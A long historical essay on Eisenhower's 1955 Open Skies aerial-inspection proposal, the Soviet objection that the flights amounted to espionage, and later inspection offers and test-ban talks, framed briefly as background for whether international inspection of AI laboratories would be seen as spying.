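# The Open Skies proposal of 1955 and the Soviet fear that inspection meant espionage

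## What did Eisenhower propose at Geneva in July 1955?

On 21 July 1955, at a summit conference in Geneva, President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The proposal is usually called Open Skies. The Soviet leaders refused, saying that the flights would serve to collect intelligence. People still discuss the proposal mainly because Eisenhower offered access to calm fears, but the Soviet leaders saw it as spying. Anyone who wants states to inspect each other's AI data centres and laboratories has to ask whether inspection would again be taken for spying.

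### The summit and the fear of surprise attack

Eisenhower met British Prime Minister Anthony Eden, French Premier Edgar Faure and Nikolai Bulganin, chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, from 18 to 23 July 1955. It was the first such meeting of heads of government since the Potsdam conference ten years before. They spent most of their time on disarmament and the future of divided Germany, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

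Bulganin led the Soviet delegation in name, but its most powerful member was Nikita Khrushchev, first secretary of the Communist Party, who had risen to the top in the two years since Stalin's death. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, date his predominance to 1955. Their study, which they wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under contract to the American government, is a main source for Soviet disarmament policy in these years. They could not interview any of the Soviet participants and admit that their evidence on motives is circumstantial, so their account of what Moscow proposed is better supported than their explanation of why.

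Both sides had reason to fear surprise attack. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union without warning in June 1941, and Japan had bombed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that December. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and an attacker who used them first might do in a day what had taken the armies of 1941 years. The State Department's *Delegation Record of the First Plenary Session of the Geneva Conference* (1955) shows that Eisenhower spoke of frightful surprise attacks, and of the need for effective mutual inspection, in his opening speech on 18 July. The Soviet government had proposed its own scheme against surprise attack two months earlier. The two governments agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy, above all about what should come first.

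### Inspection first or disarmament first

Inspection is access that a state grants to another state or a third party to check what it is doing. The Soviet plan of 1955 for control posts at airfields and Eisenhower's proposed photographic flights were both inspection, because the observed state would have agreed to them. The United States wanted inspection to be working before any state gave up weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first.

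The quarrel began in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, put a plan before the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity in atomic energy and license the rest. Baruch had started from an earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory he added mandatory inspection of nuclear sites, sanctions against violators, and a rule that no member of the Security Council could veto either. The United States would give up its bombs in stages. Each reduction would follow only after a stage of international control had taken effect, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme.

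Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. States would first sign a convention banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. They would consider how to make sure everyone observed the ban only after it was in force, according to *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

Each side proposed an order of steps that favoured itself. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until inspectors were at work inside the Soviet Union, while Gromyko's required it to destroy them before anyone had looked at what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's conclusion, forty years later, that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of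 his own atomic bomb". If he was right, changing the order of the steps would not have saved the talks. The Soviet delegation abstained when the commission voted at the end of December 1946, the plan lapsed early in 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

After Stalin's death the two positions moved closer, though not steadily. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the Soviet government agreed in September 1954 to negotiate on the basis of a British and French memorandum that proposed cutting nuclear and conventional forces together, in stages. This seemed to drop the old demand for an immediate ban, but in February 1955 Moscow revived it and called for the destruction of all nuclear stocks at once. American officials replied that no plan would work without "an airtight inspection plan" and that Moscow had flatly refused to open its atomic areas, according to a press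 report of the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. In March Moscow moved back toward the Western position.

The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955 went further than any of these. It accepted Western figures for the size of the great powers' armed forces and the Western timing for nuclear disarmament, and it called for an end to nuclear tests. It also conceded, as Western delegates had argued for years, that a state could hide bombs from inspectors or make them in secret.

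Moscow concluded from that concession, as Washington did not, that states distrusted each other too much to let foreigners into the industrial plants on which their security rested. An agreement that supposedly provided for such access would only "create a false sense of security". Moscow therefore proposed to settle the political quarrels of the Cold War and let confidence grow. Meanwhile, during the first stage of cuts in conventional forces, control posts would stand "at large ports, at railway junctions, on main motor highways, and in aerodromes" to warn of preparations for a surprise attack. An international control organ would work beside them, with powers that grew over time and unlimited access to "objects of control", which the proposal did not define.

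"Disarmament first" slightly oversimplifies the Soviet position by the summer of 1955, since some inspection would have started along with the cuts. This was not enough for the Western governments. According to a June 1955 report in Papers Past, they objected that the plan did not make clear that inspectors would be in position before disarmament began, and did not clearly allow them to go wherever they wished. The plan also required all overseas bases to close in 1956 and 1957, which would have hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union, and it referred any violation to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

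The American delegate James Wadsworth said on 12 May that he was gratified to see the Soviet Union accept so many Western ideas. Six days later the Western delegates suspended the talks until after the summit, although the Soviets objected. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the West never explored the Soviet offer, so nobody found out how far Moscow would have gone. They also allow that the offer may have been a tactic to slow the arming of West Germany, and the record doesn't settle whether it was sincere.

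### The statement of 21 July

Bulganin chaired the discussion of disarmament on the afternoon of 21 July. He asked the Western governments what they thought of the May proposal and submitted a revised version. It set ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also included a pledge by the four powers at the conference not to use nuclear weapons first. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference to the Department of State* records the full exchange.

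Eisenhower spoke next and did not discuss the Soviet figures. He began by saying that no disarmament agreement is sound unless inspection and reporting cover every part of it. He said agreements without adequate inspection on both sides make war more likely.

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) admitted that the United States had found no scientific or other method of inspection "which would make certain of the elimination of nuclear weapons". As far as he knew, no other country had found one. His government also knew of no way to be certain what a state really spent on arms, which was a problem for the plan to control military budgets that Faure had brought to Geneva. Eisenhower concluded that many past disarmament proposals promised more than inspection could guarantee.

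Eisenhower's difficulty was verification, which means judging from inspection and other evidence whether a state is keeping an agreement. If the Soviet Union had signed a ban on nuclear weapons in 1955, American officials would have combined what inspectors saw at the factories, what the accounts showed and what their own intelligence services knew, and they still could not have ruled out a hidden stock of bombs. The Soviet government had conceded nearly the same point on 10 May. It concluded that political trust had to come before thorough inspection, whereas Eisenhower concluded that governments should start with whatever inspection could do, and test it.

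Eisenhower thought inspection could guard against surprise attack. He addressed the Soviet delegates and proposed two steps for their two countries alone, to begin "very quickly" without waiting for a disarmament treaty.

Eisenhower first proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end". Each government would list the military installations across its whole country and give the list to the other.

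The second step was photography from the air. Each country would provide the other with "ample facilities for aerial reconnaissance" on its own soil. The visitors could take as many pictures as they chose and carry them home to study. Eisenhower did not explain how the two steps fit together, but the natural reading is that the photographs were a way to check what each country had declared in its blueprint. If the blueprint showed an airfield with thirty bombers, the other country could photograph the airfield and count them. Regular flights might also have shown bombers or troops gathering for an attack.

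He made large claims for this. It would convince the world that the two countries were protecting each other against a great surprise attack, and by lowering tension it would make a full system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. What he proposed, he assured them, "would be but a beginning". (In the record of the speech as he gave it, there is an "I think" in that sentence, which the published text omits.)

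In the rest of the statement, Eisenhower proposed that the four governments tell their representatives on the United Nations Subcommittee on Disarmament, where the earlier talks had taken place, to give priority to studying inspection and to try out methods step by step. The United States would reduce its arms together with everyone else once a system of inspection "is proved", as far as the system could give assured results. This followed the order the United States had proposed in 1946, with inspection first and cuts in proportion to what inspectors could check.

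A thunderstorm put out the lights as Eisenhower finished speaking. Faure and Eden praised the speech, and Eden also proposed joint inspection of the forces facing each other in Europe. Bulganin was cordial and suggested that the foreign ministers work on a recommendation.

### What the offer left out

The most obvious omission was any reduction in arms. Eisenhower gave no figures or dates for cuts, and his two steps would not have required either side to give up any soldiers or bombs. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the Western leaders at Geneva did not even mention the disarmament positions they had defended that spring. They answered Bulganin's plan only by saying that fixed control posts were not enough to prevent surprise attack. In September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, placed a "reservation" on all the American positions from before the summit, including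 the force levels that Moscow had accepted in May.

The offer also covered only the two countries themselves. Eisenhower spoke of facilities "within our countries", so the flights would not have covered American bases overseas or the territory of either side's allies. This limit mattered more to Moscow than to Washington, since the United States had bases within reach of the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable near the United States. In October, however, Washington proposed extending the plan to other countries.

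The statement also left out many practical terms, including how many flights there would be, who would fly them, and what would happen if the pictures showed a false entry in the blueprint. Some of these details had to be left to experts, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955) lists an American outline plan for carrying out the proposal, followed by a supplementary memorandum.

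Eisenhower set no limit on what the cameras could record or how the other side could use the pictures, an omission that bears directly on the Soviet fear of espionage. An observer at a railway junction sees only what passes through it, but an aircraft on its way to count bombers at an airfield also photographs the factories, rail lines and air defences below. This is collateral information, meaning anything an inspector learns beyond whether the other state is keeping the agreement. Since the offer limited no weapons, there was very little to comply with. The photographs could show whether the blueprint was accurate and whether an attack was being prepared, but nearly everything else in them would have been collateral.

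Each side already knew something about the other from unilateral monitoring, which means watching a rival without its cooperation, through spies, intercepted signals or (some years later) satellites. In *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador in Moscow, records Khrushchev referring to the "fragmentary information" that both countries' intelligence services then had. Eisenhower's proposed flights would have added to this information with the consent of the country being overflown.

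Khrushchev rejected the offer at the same buffet, on the evening of 21 July, as little more than a means of gathering intelligence. The foreign ministers took up disarmament again in Geneva that autumn. Bloomfield and colleagues record that the ministers finally admitted they could not reconcile their positions on disarmament or its control.

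## Why did the Soviet leaders refuse?

Khrushchev rejected the proposal in conversation on the evening of the speech, and the Soviet government explained its reasons in writing over the next year. Khrushchev privately complained mostly about intelligence gathering, while Bulganin publicly objected mostly that the plan contained no disarmament. The Soviet government also made its own inspection offers between 1956 and 1963, and these are better evidence of what it feared than either man's words.

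### The conversation at the buffet

On 21 July Eisenhower explained his idea to Khrushchev and Molotov, the foreign minister, at the buffet in the Palais des Nations. Bohlen, who was there and wrote the American record, called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the exchange would help neither disarmament nor security and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had.

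He told Eisenhower, politely and very frankly, that he believed him sincere but could not share Bulganin's optimism about the day's meeting. He added that the meeting had lightened the work of the Subcommittee on Disarmament, which would now have very little to do. Bohlen reported the remark without comment, but it reads like sarcasm.

Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, then joined the group and said that as a military man he agreed with Khrushchev. Eisenhower explained that he had wanted one concrete first step to reassure people against surprise attack. Khrushchev answered that the way to lower tension was to reduce armaments, and correctly pointed out that the plan left them as they were and even allowed for more.

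Eisenhower finally appealed to Zhukov as a fellow soldier. He said that during the war Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev both replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each country that the other was not about to attack.

The same photographs could reassure the United States and help it choose targets. A picture of a Soviet bomber base might have shown American officials that no attack was under way that week. It would also have shown them where the base was, which would still be useful if war broke out. When Eisenhower gave a Soviet marshal an example of how useful such pictures would be, he also reminded him of their use in war.

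Popular accounts, such as the History Channel's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, often say that Khrushchev called the plan an "espionage plot". Bohlen's memorandum does not contain the phrase. The most likely source is Eisenhower's 1963 memoir, *Mandate for Change*. The State Department's editors cite page 521 of the memoir for Eisenhower's own account of the conversation, which they describe as "essentially along these lines". If the phrase does come from the memoir, it relies on Eisenhower's memory, eight years later, of remarks he had heard in translation. Bohlen knew Russian and, judging by the file number, wrote his account within a day.

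In Bohlen's account, Khrushchev called the plan "little more than a means of acquiring intelligence information", which hardly differs in substance from calling it a plot. But Bohlen has him saying that both sides would acquire the information, whereas a plot implies one side acting against the other. The safest reading is that from the first evening he objected to the collection of intelligence, and that the accusation of a plot is less well attested. The Soviet press was blunter than he was. Time recalled two years later that *Pravda* had denounced the idea as "spying" and that Bulganin had tried to laugh it off.

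### No inspection without disarmament

On 4 August, Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that aerial photography would not give the expected results, because both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it wanted.

At the end of August the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge outlined the plan to the United Nations subcommittee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sparring on Arms* (1955), a newsletter article based on press reports, lists the main terms. Each government would declare the strength, command structure and location of all its major land, sea and air forces, and list all its military plants and installations. Governments would exchange this information in stages, beginning with the least sensitive items that bore on surprise attack. Each country would fly its own aircraft over the other, with people from the inspected country aboard, and would have the airfields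 and communications it needed to report home quickly. Observers on the ground and at sea would also check the declared information.

The staging and the escorts might have eased Soviet fears a little, but the list of military plants could only have increased them, because a tank factory's address is almost no help in predicting whether an attack will come the following week.

Bulganin answered in a letter to Eisenhower dated 19 September. The White House released it on the 23rd, and Molotov's speech to the United Nations became public the same day. Both men avoided an outright refusal. Bulganin wrote that "in principle, we have no objections to this proposal", but the objections he then raised amounted to a refusal.

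He mainly argued that control and gradual disarmament formed "an indissoluble unity". Photographs and military data, he said, would matter only once the powers had agreed to reduce their arms and begun to prohibit atomic weapons. Recent American conduct gave his argument some support. That month, Stassen had put all earlier American positions on force levels in doubt. James Reston of the *New York Times* had also reported that Donald Quarles, the Air Force secretary, told foreign air attachés that the United States would rest its security on overwhelming air-atomic power and the capacity to retaliate. A Soviet official who read this could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to look at Soviet forces and had no plans to cut its own.

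Eisenhower sent a short reply on 11 October, while he was recovering from a heart attack. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955), he described the plan "not as a cure-all" but as a way to create a fresh atmosphere that would help the two governments make more progress on inspection and reductions. He said he would also accept Bulganin's ground inspection teams if Bulganin thought they would help.

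In March 1956 Eisenhower went further and offered to stop making atomic and hydrogen bombs if the Soviet Union helped to set up a satisfactory inspection system, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Arms Control Plan*. Bulganin told reporters that this was "a very interesting letter and a very good one". Later that month the American delegation proposed a first-phase ceiling of 2.5 million men each for the largest armies, subject to safeguards. The American position now included some disarmament, but inspection still had to come first. In July Gromyko accepted the 2.5 million ceiling as a first step, but not the safeguards.

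Bulganin also applied the demand for disarmament to his own plan for control posts. This is the best evidence that the demand was not a pretext, a condition that Moscow expected Washington never to meet. Eisenhower had agreed to the Soviet posts on the assumption that Moscow would agree to his flights. Bulganin could have tried to get the posts alone, which would have put Soviet observers at American ports and airfields. Instead, he wrote to Eisenhower on 11 September 1956 that the posts had value only "as an integral part of the reduction of armaments and armed forces". The letter appears in NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956), a paper for the allied governments. However, a government that wanted no foreign inspectors at all would also have found this condition convenient.

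### Bases, allies and mistrust

Bulganin also complained that the plan "completely omits from consideration" forces outside the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States had bases in many foreign countries, and the Soviet Union had military ties with several allies. He asked whether these countries' governments would let foreign aircraft photograph their sovereign territory.

The first American answer missed the point. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Stassen simply repeated that the exchange should run from one end of each country to the other, which still left out the overseas bases. But on 7 October the United States proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, and that would have covered its bases there. Moscow did not accept this either. The complaint about bases had been a fair criticism of the July offer, but answering it did not change the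 Soviet position. (The extension would presumably have opened the territory of Moscow's allies too, so it was not a pure concession.)

The Soviet leaders also doubted Eisenhower's claim that the flights would cure mistrust. In November 1956 their government still maintained that aerial photography would not solve the problems of supervising disarmament and preventing aggression.

Nobody had tried Open Skies, so neither side could show that its view was right. Other governments wanted to find out which was. In December 1955 the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to confidence-building measures, such as Eisenhower's inspection flights and Bulganin's control posts, and to whatever disarmament was already feasible under safeguards. The Soviet Union opposed the resolution, although the text named the Soviet scheme alongside the American one. On 1 February 1956 Bulganin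 again declined to take part in aerial inspection.

On 21 March 1956 the United States proposed a trial in a strip of land 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country. It also proposed an exchange of technical missions to study methods of inspection. The Soviet Union rejected the trial and did not accept the missions.

Fear of spying explains this refusal less well than the others. The trial strip would have covered 30,000 square miles, less than half of one per cent of Soviet territory. If Moscow had worried only about what the cameras would record, it could have asked for a strip of empty steppe. It may have feared that a successful trial would make the full plan harder to refuse, or it may just have been keeping to its rule that inspection should not begin before disarmament.

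### "That kind of intelligence"

By the summer of 1956 Eisenhower thought Moscow was refusing mainly because it regarded the flights as spying. In August he wrote to Bulganin that, as he understood it, the Soviet government rejected them because they "would be an intelligence operation". He pointed out that a complete exchange of blueprints would come first. The flights, he said, would show each country that the other was not preparing a sudden massive attack and, later, that it was carrying out whatever disarmament they agreed on. "Surely that kind of intelligence is desirable and necessary", he wrote.

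He conceded that the flights would gather intelligence but argued that it would be harmless. This answer was inadequate because the cameras could not have recorded only harmless intelligence. They would have captured collateral information on the same film, and he proposed no way to keep it out.

Some Americans had noticed within weeks of the Geneva speech that the exchange would be unequal. In September 1955 the Federation of American Scientists reported general agreement that the United States would gain much more from the flights than the Soviet Union. The location and size of most American installations were already well known, whereas the Soviet Union had apparently hidden its construction of an intercontinental bomber fleet until recently. One correspondent to the *Washington Post* compared the offer to a request for "a perfect map of bomber targets" in the Soviet Union.

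The charge of spying can be reconciled with Bulganin's statement to the Supreme Soviet that either country could hide anything it liked from the cameras, because the two claims concern different objects. A government can put bombers under cover or disperse them, so photographs cannot prove that no attack is coming. It cannot hide a steelworks, a rail junction or a two-mile runway, which an enemy would want to find on a map. Aerial photography could therefore have been useful for choosing targets even if it was a poor way to verify peaceful intentions.

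### Where Moscow would allow cameras

In October 1956 Eisenhower told Bulganin that all plans for limiting atomic weapons required systems of inspection and control, "both of which your Government has steadfastly refused to accept". This was too sweeping, since Moscow had proposed its own control posts in May 1955. At the foreign ministers' meeting in autumn 1955, and again in March 1956, Soviet representatives had said they were ready to discuss aerial photography at some future stage of disarmament. A few weeks after Eisenhower's letter, they proposed an area where it could be carried out.

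The Soviet declaration of 17 November 1956 listed disarmament proposals, with a clause on aerial photography near the end. Since May, the four Western powers had insisted that any control organization must have the right to aerial reconnaissance from the start. The Soviet government repeated its view that photography solved nothing. But because the West had made it a condition of agreement, Moscow was ready to consider flights over Europe, up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces (500 miles in the New Zealand Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*). The states under the flights would have to consent.

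The NATO paper includes an analysis, supplied by a member government, of what such a zone would cover. In the west, it would include all of West Germany and the Low Countries, substantial parts of France and some of eastern England. In the east, it would include East Germany, most of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and a small piece of the Soviet Union. The analysts could not tell where the zone ended in the north and south, or whether Moscow would allow the flights without the rest of its package, which included closing all foreign bases within two years.

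Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising earlier that month, and NATO officials thought the declaration was essentially a propaganda diversion. That may explain its timing, but not the clause on photography, which the same paper describes as at least ostensibly an attempt to meet the United States half way. Moscow conceded little, however, because the flights would have been almost entirely over other countries. In July the French delegate, Jules Moch, had suggested a compromise with small zones inside both the Soviet Union and the United States. Moscow's version excluded the United States and nearly all Soviet territory.

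On 30 April 1957 the Soviet delegation in London added a second zone, consisting of Soviet territory east of the 108th meridian and American territory west of the 90th. Moscow was now offering to let foreign aircraft photograph a very large area of its own country, which is hard to reconcile with hostility to all inspection. But the Soviet half, which ran from about Lake Baikal to the Pacific, was among the emptiest parts of the country. It excluded the industrial cities of European Russia and the Urals, as well as the nuclear and missile test ranges in Kazakhstan. Washington did not accept the exchange, whose American half ran from roughly the Mississippi to the Pacific and included the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, near Omaha.

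Experts from ten countries met in Geneva in November and December 1958 to study how to prevent surprise attack. The Western experts wanted to discuss what radar, cameras and ground observers could detect. The Soviet delegation offered control posts and an aerial inspection zone in Europe, but tied them to a one-third cut in foreign forces there and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The conference ended without agreement, divided over much the same point as Bulganin and Eisenhower three years earlier.

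These offers make it unlikely that the Soviet leaders opposed all inspection, but they fit two other reasons for the refusal. Moscow always tied the flights to disarmament, which is consistent with Bulganin's argument that the two belonged together. It also drew the zones to keep most of what it wanted to hide away from the cameras, which is consistent with the fear of spying.

### Antarctica and the "contradiction" of 1959

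The Soviet government came close to saying that the two were one problem. Khrushchev told the General Assembly on 18 September 1959 that his government was submitting "highly important proposals" on disarmament that day. The speech is in *On Peaceful Co-existence*, a 1961 Moscow collection.

The Soviet proposal described a "contradiction" between the need to give foreign inspectors access to military facilities and the fear that, until disarmament was complete, someone might use the information "to the detriment of national security". The political scientists Coe and Vaynman quote this passage in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, taking it from a later work by Kokeyev and Androsov. The Soviet solution was to disarm in stages and expand inspection at each stage, including intrusive inspections.

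On this reasoning, disarmament had to keep pace with inspection because it made inspection safer. An inspector who finds a missile base has found a target for an enemy, but the enemy has less to attack it with if both sides have already given up most of their missiles and bombers. Bulganin may have insisted on disarmament partly to address Khrushchev's worry about intelligence. The 1959 text supports that reading, but it comes four years after the refusal, and nothing in the record of 1955 shows that the Soviet leaders already thought disarmament would make inspection safer.

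They also worried about authority. In the same passage, the Soviet government feared that inspection might become "a kind of foreign patronage". A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman also quote, ranks this second among Soviet concerns, after military vulnerability. According to the paper, the Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to any rival source of authority on their territory that they did not directly control. This would help explain why they turned down even the small demonstration strip, where foreign officials would have had rights of their own whatever the cameras saw.

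On 1 December 1959 the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty. Observers from each of the main parties may enter any station on the continent at any time and fly over any part of it. As far as access goes, this is more than Eisenhower had asked for in 1955. Coe and Vaynman take it as a sign that Moscow was not refusing inspection elsewhere because of unfamiliarity, principle or ideology. (Their sentence, as printed, has the inspections taking place "on Soviet territory". They must have meant "not on Soviet territory", because the treaty applies only south of 60 degrees south, and they go on to argue that the inspections did not threaten other Soviet military capabilities.)

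The Soviet Union had no missile bases to reveal in Antarctica and no population to govern there, so the Antarctic Treaty shows that Moscow would accept very free inspection where it revealed little. But the treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, which gave inspectors a prohibition to check, as Bulganin had demanded. The treaty therefore doesn't show whether the fear of spying or the lack of disarmament mattered more to Moscow in 1955.

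### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban help more in distinguishing between the two explanations. A ban would have limited both sides' weapons from its first day, so Soviet leaders could not complain that they were being asked to accept inspection without disarmament. If they still objected to inspectors on Soviet soil, they must have had another reason.

Seismographs could detect an underground explosion from far away, but they could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted the right to send a team to inspect the site when the instruments left doubt. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union agreed that more information would sometimes be necessary but wanted the inspections to be voluntary. It argued that mandatory inspections would gather "information not relevant to the purpose of verification – in short, espionage".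 Moscow was objecting to the collateral information that a few people might gather at the site of a tremor, a much smaller intrusion than Eisenhower's plan to photograph the whole country.

Moscow later accepted some inspections in principle, and the two sides then argued over how many. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three a year on Soviet territory. He believed an American negotiator had said this would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and Moscow would not go above three.

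The gap between the two quotas made little difference to the chance of catching a violation. Suppose the instruments left a hundred tremors a year unexplained and one of them was an illegal test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it under the Soviet quota and a 7 per cent chance under the American one. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but a government planning a secret test would still have faced fairly similar odds under either quota. It is also not obvious that four more visits a year would have exposed much more of the Soviet Union, and the two sides had not settled how large an area a team could search.

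Domestic politics probably explains part of the deadlock, since Kennedy needed the Senate to approve any treaty and Khrushchev felt he had already been misled once about the number of inspections. But the Soviet government still seems to have considered each inspection harmful while being willing to accept a few. It would not have offered three if it had opposed inspection on principle. If it had objected only to inspection without disarmament, it would have had little reason to stop at three.

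Khrushchev withdrew the offer in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. He said he would not open his country to NATO spies, and he proposed a treaty that left out underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect the other's explosions without inspectors.

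## Was Open Skies a plan to spy?

The Soviet charge raises the questions of whether Eisenhower's offer was sincere and whether the flights would have served espionage even if it was. American records, most of them secret at the time, suggest that the offer was sincere, although some of the people who worked on it were at least as interested in the credit the United States would get if Moscow refused. The records also leave little doubt that the flights would have served espionage. Eight days after the speech, the American defence secretary asked his planners to keep in mind what intelligence the flights might gather besides warning of an attack.

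### The Pentagon's own fear of disclosure

*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956*, Condit's (1998) official history, summarizes the US Defense Department's position on disarmament in January 1955, six months before Geneva. The department opposed any agreement that started with each side disclosing its forces and letting the other verify them. It argued that this would help a potential aggressor by revealing the other country's "hidden and most important military assets", without any real reduction in arms.

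Khrushchev and Bulganin made almost the same argument against Open Skies later that year. The American officials even feared a "false sense of security", the phrase the Soviet government used in its May proposal.

American officials still wanted the disarmament talks to go on. They hoped to show allies and neutral countries what the Soviet position really was, and to stop other Western governments from signing agreements that rested on promises. Neither aim required Soviet agreement, and the officials assumed Moscow would reject any inspection thorough enough to work.

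The State Department disagreed. Its officials thought a disarmament agreement with good safeguards would be safer than an arms race, because the Soviet Union would soon have enough nuclear weapons to ruin the United States. The National Security Council, where the president met his senior foreign and military advisers, could not reconcile the two departments. In March Eisenhower assigned Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, to work on the problem full-time.

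In his report of 26 May, Stassen proposed that both sides disclose their armaments, freeze them at existing levels and admit inspectors with unrestricted rights. A freeze would have kept the American lead in nuclear weapons, which John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, saw as an advantage of the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that Stassen was assuming the Soviet Union would accept military inferiority. They also thought he overestimated how well the plan would protect against surprise attack.

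At the council on 30 June, Dulles said that the United States had to make some progress on disarmament or risk losing allies and the use of overseas bases. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that effective inspection would mean vast policing and spying systems on both sides. Eisenhower was more hopeful and thought such a proposal would at least show whether the Soviets had changed their minds about inspection. He put off a decision and ordered a further study of inspection, but he made his offer at Geneva before the study was finished.

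### From Quantico to Geneva

The offer came from Nelson Rockefeller, the president's special assistant for Cold War psychological strategy. From June 5 to 10, 1955, he brought together eleven scholars and officials at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, as the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel. The name referred to the vulnerabilities of the Soviet bloc. The State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* records that Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the panel and wrote to Rockefeller on its behalf.

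Rostow's book *Open Skies* (1982) is the fullest account by anyone who took part. The panel recommended that both sides agree to inspect each other's forces and installations, without limiting any weapons until they had learned from experience whether inspection worked. That experience would then help them design a system of control. The panel also recommended that, if Moscow refused, the United States propose a convention allowing aircraft of any country to fly over any other for peaceful purposes.

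Rockefeller's group drafted a second proposal for use if the first failed, so its members can't have been very confident of agreement. A refusal could also have been useful to them, since he had assembled them to find ways of putting the Soviet government on the defensive. But the idea of learning about inspection by trying it was reasonable, and Eisenhower made the same argument at Geneva.

At least one American official thought the panel was far too trusting. In *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, a memorandum on the panel's report, Army lieutenant colonel Corso (1955) complained that the panel's members did not understand communism. He rejected their view that arms control depends on trust, because he thought communists could not be trusted, and he called it an illusion that Soviet leaders were acting from fear of American strength. He would hardly have attacked the report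 for wishful thinking if it had been a plain propaganda exercise. None of his ten objections mentions aerial inspection, so he probably did not see it as the report's main idea.

Rockefeller then took the proposals to the president, which annoyed Dulles. On 12 July Rockefeller left Dulles a copy of a booklet for Eisenhower called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles skimmed it and found that many of its proposals went against his department's policy. He told Rockefeller that he had "grave question as to the propriety" of the president taking such advice from outside the State Department, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955). At this stage Dulles seems to have been defending his position as the president's main adviser on foreign policy. It is unclear whether he objected to the flights themselves.

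On 18 and 19 July Rockefeller worked on the idea in Paris with Stassen, Radford and two senior defence officials. They reached Geneva on the 20th and discussed it that evening with Eisenhower and Dulles at the president's villa. Livingston Merchant, an assistant secretary of state, came in as the meeting began. According to his account, printed in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*, nobody argued against the proposal, and the debate was mostly about whether Eisenhower should present it on its own or within a longer statement on disarmament.

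Radford's silence is odd, since three weeks earlier he had told the National Security Council that inspection meant spying on both sides. He may have expected Moscow to refuse, in which case he had little reason to object. He may also have thought that photographs of the Soviet Union were worth allowing Soviet flights over the United States. The other service chiefs had no chance to object, because nobody formally consulted the Joint Chiefs until after the speech.

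### What the flights would bring back

The National Security Council discussed the offer again on 28 July, a week after Eisenhower made it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told the members that its purpose was to end the possibility of massive surprise attack. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, added that the plan would reduce fear because states would know where a potential enemy's forces were. The Soviet leaders disliked this disclosure more than anything else in the plan.

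The next day Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs for a practical outline of the scheme. According to Condit, he told them that the main aim was to guard against surprise attack, but they should also consider the possibility of "obtaining other information of great intelligence value". This is the nearest thing in the American records to an admission that the Soviet charge was right. Wilson was asking for collateral information, though he did not use the term. But he put it second and wrote after the speech, so his request shows what the Pentagon hoped to get from the plan, and much less about why Eisenhower proposed it.

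The Intelligence Advisory Committee, on which the chiefs of the intelligence agencies sat, took up the president's proposal on 26 July, five days after the speech, and gave it to a task force. In August the task force classed the proposal under security rather than disarmament and wrote that it "would superimpose on existing means of intelligence collection" a method based on direct observation. The papers are in a file named after its first item, the committee's unrelated *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955).

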